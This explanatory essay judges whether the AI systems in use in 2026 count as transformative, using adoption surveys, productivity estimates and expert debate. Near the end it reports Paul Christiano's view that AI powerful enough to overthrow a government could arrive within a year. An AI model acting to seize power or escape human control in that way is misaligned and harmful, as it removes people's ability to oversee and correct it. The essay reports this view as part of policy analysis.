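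Minimums avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. This makes them the best of the three rules, since nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. But a single set of minimums would exclude nuclear weapons, so each level needs its own. The narrow level could require an extremity of 4 in an area on which people's lives or freedom depend. The middle level could require a generality of 4 and an extremity of 2, and the radical level a generality of 4 and an extremity of 5. Surveillance would then be narrowly transformative and the research system radically transformative in the ambitious cases, but neither would reach any level in the cautious cases.

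The procedure can give very different answers for the same system, but it at least shows which assumptions the disagreement depends on. Fisher and Severini (2025) would probably expect such different answers. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they argue that disputes about whether advanced AI will be transformative are philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. The research case partly supports them, because the assumed delay of 5 or 15 years comes from a view of how past technologies spread. But the share of research that AI can do is a fact about the technology, and people can test it.

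### How good was the 2021 forecast?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone made such a judgement in 2021, when they named advanced offline reinforcement learning and scaled language models as plausible and relatively quick paths to the middle level. They thought AI might reach that level within a decade. In a footnote, they described the two paths as examples rather than predictions.

Scaled language models went on to do very well on a widely used test of knowledge in many subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent in 2020. By 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues, several models scored over 86 per cent, close to the level of human experts. The leading general-purpose AI systems are now based on language models.

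Offline reinforcement learning has not had comparable success as a separate technology. Reinforcement learning became important for training language models, but mostly in its online form, in which a model learns from its own new attempts and not only from old records. Offline reinforcement learning and language modeling also partly merged. In 2021 Lili Chen and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of past decisions, much as developers train language models on text.

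Language models, one of the two examples, became a major technology. That is a respectable result but weak evidence of foresight, because GPT-3 had appeared the year before and the promise of language models was already visible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also gave no probabilities, which makes the forecast hard to score. If they had put the chance of wide use by 2026 at 70 per cent for language models and 30 per cent for offline reinforcement learning, their average squared error would have been 0.09, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50 per cent for both. Even a perfect score would not show that they were right about the level of transformation, because a technology can be widely used without being transformative.

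The expert panel's forecasts are easier to check. Tetlock and Karger report that the median expert expected AI to assist in 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level. The median expert also gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Solving one would show how capable AI is, but not how much it has changed the rest of society. The working-hours forecast is more relevant to generality because it concerns use.

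### Labels for laws and plans

Developers need to know whether a law applies to a model before they release it, and ideally before they build it. LawAI lists this "ex ante clarity" among the qualities a legal definition should perhaps have. "Transformative" does badly by this standard. Courts in many countries also interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge might apply a law on "transformative AI" to any software that has changed an industry.

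Regulators can use a stand-in that is easier to measure, but it may become outdated as the technology changes. LawAI gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could do at least 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade. Waiting until the technology is better understood also has a drawback, known as the Collingridge dilemma: by then, people may depend on the technology too much to accept new rules.

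The amount of computing power used to train a model is one such stand-in. Sarma and colleagues point out that it is relatively easy to observe, but that it does not determine what a model can do and that developers may game a threshold based on it. Cotra's work shows that it is only loosely tied to transformation. She used six methods to estimate the computing power needed for a transformative model, and Epoch AI reports that the central estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations, a ten-trillion-fold difference.

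Tests of what a model can do are usually better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. A capability test can nearly settle how serious this kind of danger is, because a single malicious user might be enough to cause a disaster. A broad transformation needs millions of users, so a capability test covers only the first of Sarma and colleagues' three stages.

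Even the first stage is hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach near-perfect scores on leading tests within two years, after which the tests can't measure further progress. METR reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Asking people who use the models doesn't solve this either. METR found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

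Test results can also differ greatly from ordinary use. In a passage quoted by Ftrain, Anthropic compared METR's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.5 with how people used its programming tool. In the tests, the model had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only about one in a thousand of the tool's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the figures are not directly comparable, because five hours is the time a person would need and 42 minutes is the time the tool ran. They still show why a test without interruptions or real consequences is a poor guide to what happens in an office.

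Planners have an easier task than legislators because they can prepare without deciding whether to call an AI system transformative. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing a trigger for action that suits each policy. Security measures should begin when new capabilities appear, since these can be dangerous before many people use them. Retraining schemes for workers can wait for signs such as job losses.

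If preparing for a change costs C and would prevent harm worth D, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of the change is greater than C ÷ D. For example, a scheme that costs £100 million and would prevent £5 billion of harm is worthwhile if the probability is above 2 per cent. The case for early action is strongest when the change would be irreversible. A parliament can later repeal a limit on surveillance that proves unnecessary, but it may be unable to pass one once the government can watch everyone.

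## Do the AI systems in use in 2026 already qualify?

Huge numbers of people have used language models since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so we can judge these systems by their effects so far as well as by forecasts. Generality, fundamentality and extremity describe how a technology has changed society, while most news about AI concerns what it can do. AI's capabilities and its effects on society have changed at very different speeds. This section covers generative AI as a whole since ChatGPT's release, though some surveys ask about every kind of AI.

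### How widely do people use AI?

Official statistics for 2026 show many more firms using AI than a year earlier. More than a third of German companies used it (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), as did 55 per cent of Finnish enterprises (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and the consultancy Kent Applied tabulates the results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For individual workers, the best source is Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on a representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64.

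| Source | Group | Earlier share using AI | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | American firms | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Destatis | German firms with at least ten staff | 26% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
| Statistics Finland | Finnish firms | 38% (2025) | 55% (spring 2026) |
| Harvard University | American workers using generative AI for their jobs | 40.7% (November 2025) | 40.5% (August 2026) |

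The American business figures are hard to compare over time because the Census Bureau has changed its question twice. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked about the use of AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that this broader wording raised the figure from about 10 per cent to about 18. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The new name seems to have made little difference, since the next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent. Measured with the broader question, adoption grew by about two-fifths in a year, whereas a comparison with the figure from the old question would suggest that it grew two and a half times.

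Surveys of firms and surveys of workers also give very different results. Allen (2026) compared three surveys from late 2025 in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. In these surveys, 18 per cent of firms used AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Much of the gap comes from firm size. If a town has 99 shops with ten staff each and one factory with 1,000, and only the factory uses AI, then 1 per cent of the town's firms use AI but about half of its workers are employed by a firm that does.

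The share of workers who use generative AI is the most useful figure for judging generality because it counts people. It has stopped rising, at least for now. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that it reached 45.2 per cent in May 2026. By August it had fallen to 40.5 per cent, and the share of working hours in which people used generative AI had fallen from 6.3 to 5.3 per cent. Summer holidays may explain some of this, and one survey is not enough to establish a trend. But Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, reports that in polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March to 19 per cent in August. Both results could be right if existing users began using AI more often, mostly outside work.

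AI use also varies a lot by industry. In spring 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at about 40 per cent of firms in the information sector, 34 per cent in finance and insurance, and 14 per cent in retail. In this respect AI resembles computers more than electricity, which spread more evenly across industries.

The best evidence on what people use generative AI for is a survey by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they did with generative AI. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". People in many occupations use generative AI for many tasks, but in most cases fewer than half of workers do. Use is highest in business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services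 and in manual or face-to-face tasks.

Their results also show how a measure of generality can mislead. In AI companies' studies that sort users' chats into tasks, the ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61 per cent of use, compared with only 22 per cent in the workers' survey. More than 15 per cent of the chats in OpenAI's data were classed as editing documents, though only 2.4 per cent of workers have an occupation that lists this task. Without the user's occupation, a classifier can label work on a lawyer's contract and on an engineer's report as the same task, "editing". The choice of categories would therefore make an index of generality based on chats too low, and it distorts the index for patents too.

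All these figures measure use, and a technology can have many uses without changing much. For use outside work, USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports a June 2025 Census Bureau survey in which 35 per cent of adults said that someone in their household had used AI to look for information, and 12 per cent said that someone had used it for school projects. Of the ten areas of life in the judging procedure, AI has clearly changed work for some people and has probably changed education. The case that it has changed housing, food or family life is much weaker. Generality therefore scores 2 out of 5, although counting uses would give a much higher score.

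### Has AI rearranged people's working lives?

Generative AI has not reorganised most people's days. The reorganisation test counts people only if a technology has altered several hours of their ordinary day. If the 40.5 per cent of workers who use generative AI account for all of the 5.3 per cent of working hours spent using it, they use it for about 13 per cent of their working time, or about an hour in an eight-hour day. The average user would therefore fail the test. The heaviest users would pass, but Allen reports that only 12 per cent of workers were using generative AI daily in November 2025. The share who pass is probably below 12 per cent, which would put fundamentality at 2 or 3.

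Employment has changed little overall. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 per cent said AI had made no difference, 2.3 per cent that it had increased employment and 2.0 per cent that it had reduced it. Responses were almost the same two years earlier. The answers show how many firms noticed a change but not how many jobs were affected, and a firm that decides not to replace people who leave may not attribute this to AI.

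The effects may be larger in some industries. Tabarrok notes that in every sector except information, where the share was lower, at least 92 per cent of businesses reported no change. Firms can also lose work to AI without knowing it, as when someone asks a chatbot to translate a letter they would otherwise have sent to a translator. USAFacts reports that 4.5 per cent of respondents to the Census Bureau's 2025 household survey had used AI instead of hiring a person.

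The deepest changes so far are in a few kinds of intellectual work. Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in 88 hours in 2026. The expert panel had thought such a result only somewhat more likely than not by 2040. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. If Ord is right, mathematicians may spend less time proving things and more time deciding what is worth proving. That would change the basics of their subject, much as chess programs changed professional chess.

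The people who build AI have also reorganised their work. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent six months earlier. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most heavily went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Both companies sell AI, and heavy use does not prove that the work got better. METR's assessment is stronger evidence. After three months inside Anthropic, it concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. These changes are large, but they affect the work of very few people.

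Schooling and family life are harder to judge. Researchers can count how many households have used AI for homework, but it takes years to find out whether children who grew up with AI learn different things or whether their parents raise them differently.

### A large jump in ability and a small one in output

AI has improved fastest where its ability is easiest to test, and mathematics is the clearest case. According to Patel, a model in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and a model in 2024 could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025 AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Millennium Prize solution followed a year later. But even within mathematics, most of the progress has been on problems whose answers are easy to check. This progress is therefore weak evidence of how well AI would do in jobs where good work is harder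 to recognise.

Output has changed far less. The Harvard tracker estimates that in August 2026 generative AI saved American workers 2.1 per cent of all working hours. If they had used all of that time for other work, output per hour would have been about 2.1 per cent higher than without AI. That gain would average nearly 0.6 percentage points a year over the three and three-quarter years since ChatGPT's release.

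This is a fast start by historical standards. It is more than Crafts estimates steam added to British growth even at its peak, and not far below what computers added in America before 1990. But the comparison is loose, because Crafts worked from investment and prices, while the AI figure comes from a survey of workers. The AI figure is too high if workers spend some of the saved time on longer breaks, and too low if AI also improves their work or lets them do things they would not have tried without it.

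Managers have noticed even smaller effects than workers have. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. This is consistent with the workers' estimates, because an executive could easily miss a gain of 2 per cent. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

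European data are a little more encouraging. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for an association of chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) found that labour productivity was higher where more firms had adopted AI, especially for recognising images and automating processes. The method controls for lasting differences between the groups compared, so the result doesn't just reflect rich places buying more AI. But a business whose productivity is rising for other reasons may have more money to spend on AI, and Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms use it more.

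None of this comes near the growth thresholds for transformative AI. Even the lowest would require productivity growth to triple, while the executives' forecast would add less than half a percentage point a year. Extremity scores 2 on the judging procedure's scale. Without AI, output per hour would have risen by 5.7 per cent over the period, assuming growth of 1.5 per cent a year. If workers put all the time saved by AI to use, it would have risen by 8.0 per cent, or 1.4 times as much.

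### What could people still undo?

Language models are here to stay, since many people keep copies of freely available ones on their own computers. But people could still reverse most of the change these models have brought to society.

The best evidence that firms could still manage without generative AI is the shallow adoption that Bick and colleagues found. In most of the occupations where people use it, more than half of workers still do the job without it. A firm that gave it up could relearn any lost skills from the staff who had never started using it. On the tracker's figures, American workers would lose about 2 per cent of their time if generative AI disappeared tomorrow.

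Some of AI's effects are becoming harder to reverse, and some, such as the proof of a theorem, are permanent. A company that shuts a call centre can hire again, but its experienced staff will have found other jobs, and the old service becomes more expensive to restore each year. An AI company that handed its AI-led research back to people would probably fall behind its competitors. The same worry could stop a government from banning AI unless other countries did too, even though it would have the knowledge and resources to do so.

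### What are the two sides disputing?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual change. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) classed even electricity and the internet as "normal", so a "normal" technology can still be important. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan went further and called AI a "transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution". He therefore accepts that the change may eventually be very general and very fundamental. But he and Kapoor dispute how fast it will happen, and speed is one part of extremity.

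They expect slow change because a technology has to pass through stages they call invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products" and adds a last stage in which people adapt to the technology.

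The evidence from 2026 fits this account well. During the year, AI went from solving little-studied open problems in mathematics to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, while the share of working hours that involve generative AI stayed at around 5 or 6 per cent. Adoption also depends on much more than ability. Bick and colleagues found that economists' scores for how far AI could affect each occupation explain only 5 to 53 per cent of the differences in actual use, depending on the score. Clerical workers, for example, use AI less than the scores predict, possibly because of privacy and compliance rules.

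Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Even then, he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Economists who expect bottlenecks dispute the size of the change as well as its speed. If AI instantly did all the work in the 5.3 per cent of hours that now involve it, output could rise by at most 5.6 per cent, and only once, according to the formula for speeding up research (1 ÷ (1 − 0.053) ≈ 1.056). Explosive growth would require AI to keep spreading to work where it is hardly used now, including the manual and personal services where Bick and colleagues found the least use. Care and safety work may be the last to be automated, because somebody has to be responsible when things go wrong.

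Those who expect much faster change accept that AI has done little so far. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize Problem cannot yet replace a video editor. Patel's argument concerns AI research, a narrow field where a computer can quickly check whether an idea works, much as it can check a proof. Better learning methods from this research tend to help with many tasks at once. If AI automated the research, Patel expects that the field would progress as much in a year as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

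Cindy Wu, a reader, objects that somebody first has to define what counts as progress, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen. That is a fair answer for research on how machines learn, but it is less convincing for jobs in which people disagree about what good work looks like, and how general the change became would depend on those jobs.

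In a November 2026 discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of runaway improvement in AI within three years at 10 to 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 per cent. They differ mainly about whether better AI systems could keep making rapid progress with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that they could.

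But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier conversation with Patel, Erdil and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu discussed why human-level AI might take another three decades. So the more cautious side of this debate still expects a change within 14 years that could exceed anything electricity brought. Erdil and Kokotajlo both think AI could become extremely general and fundamental, and they disagree mostly about when and how suddenly.

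Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, worries about a different kind of change. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless AI companies slow down. Such a change would be extreme and perhaps irreversible. It could happen before most firms had adopted AI, and surveys of working hours would not help predict it.

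Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, suspects that runaway AI improvement is the wrong frame for discussing AI safety. Under the three dimensions, too, a sudden jump in ability matters only through the changes it brings.

### A verdict for each level

**The AI in use in 2026 is probably narrowly transformative by the original definition, but not by a stricter one.** Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require a practically irreversible change in one domain, and AI has probably caused one in mathematics. This result is odd because they meant this level for changes like nuclear weapons. Under a stricter definition, people's lives or freedom would have to depend on the domain, so progress in mathematics would not be enough. AI would meet that definition if there were proof that it had permanently shifted the balance between armies or made it impossible to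 organise opposition in some country.

**Generative AI is not yet transformative.** It arguably meets the suggested minimum of 2 for extremity, but it falls well short of 4 for generality, and most of its effects are still reversible. It is less clear whether present systems have the potential to become transformative. If every American worker used generative AI as much as today's users do, it would save about 5 per cent of all working hours (2.1 ÷ 0.405). A one-time gain of that size would make AI comparable to the light bulb. American factories gained as much every year in the 1920s, but only after their owners had redesigned them around electric motors.

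The most informative evidence would therefore be signs of redesign, such as firms that had changed their jobs and departments because of AI, or occupations in which hardly anyone could still work without it. Clear changes in at least six of the ten areas of life would also be needed. If the share of workers using AI stayed near 40 per cent and the time saved near 2 per cent for several more years, the case for even this level would become much weaker.

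The AI systems in use in 2026 are not **radically transformative**. The suggested minimum of 5 for extremity requires more than three times the usual change. If output per hour normally grows by 1.5 per cent a year, it would have to grow by more than 4.5 per cent a year for a sustained period, and the surveys show nothing near that. Whether AI will reach this level depends largely on the feedback loop that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. The best early evidence would be AI systems that kept improving much faster while the supply of chips stayed the same, since that could appear years before any effect on growth. Their predictions for 2027 will provide a first check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry about as fast as a person.
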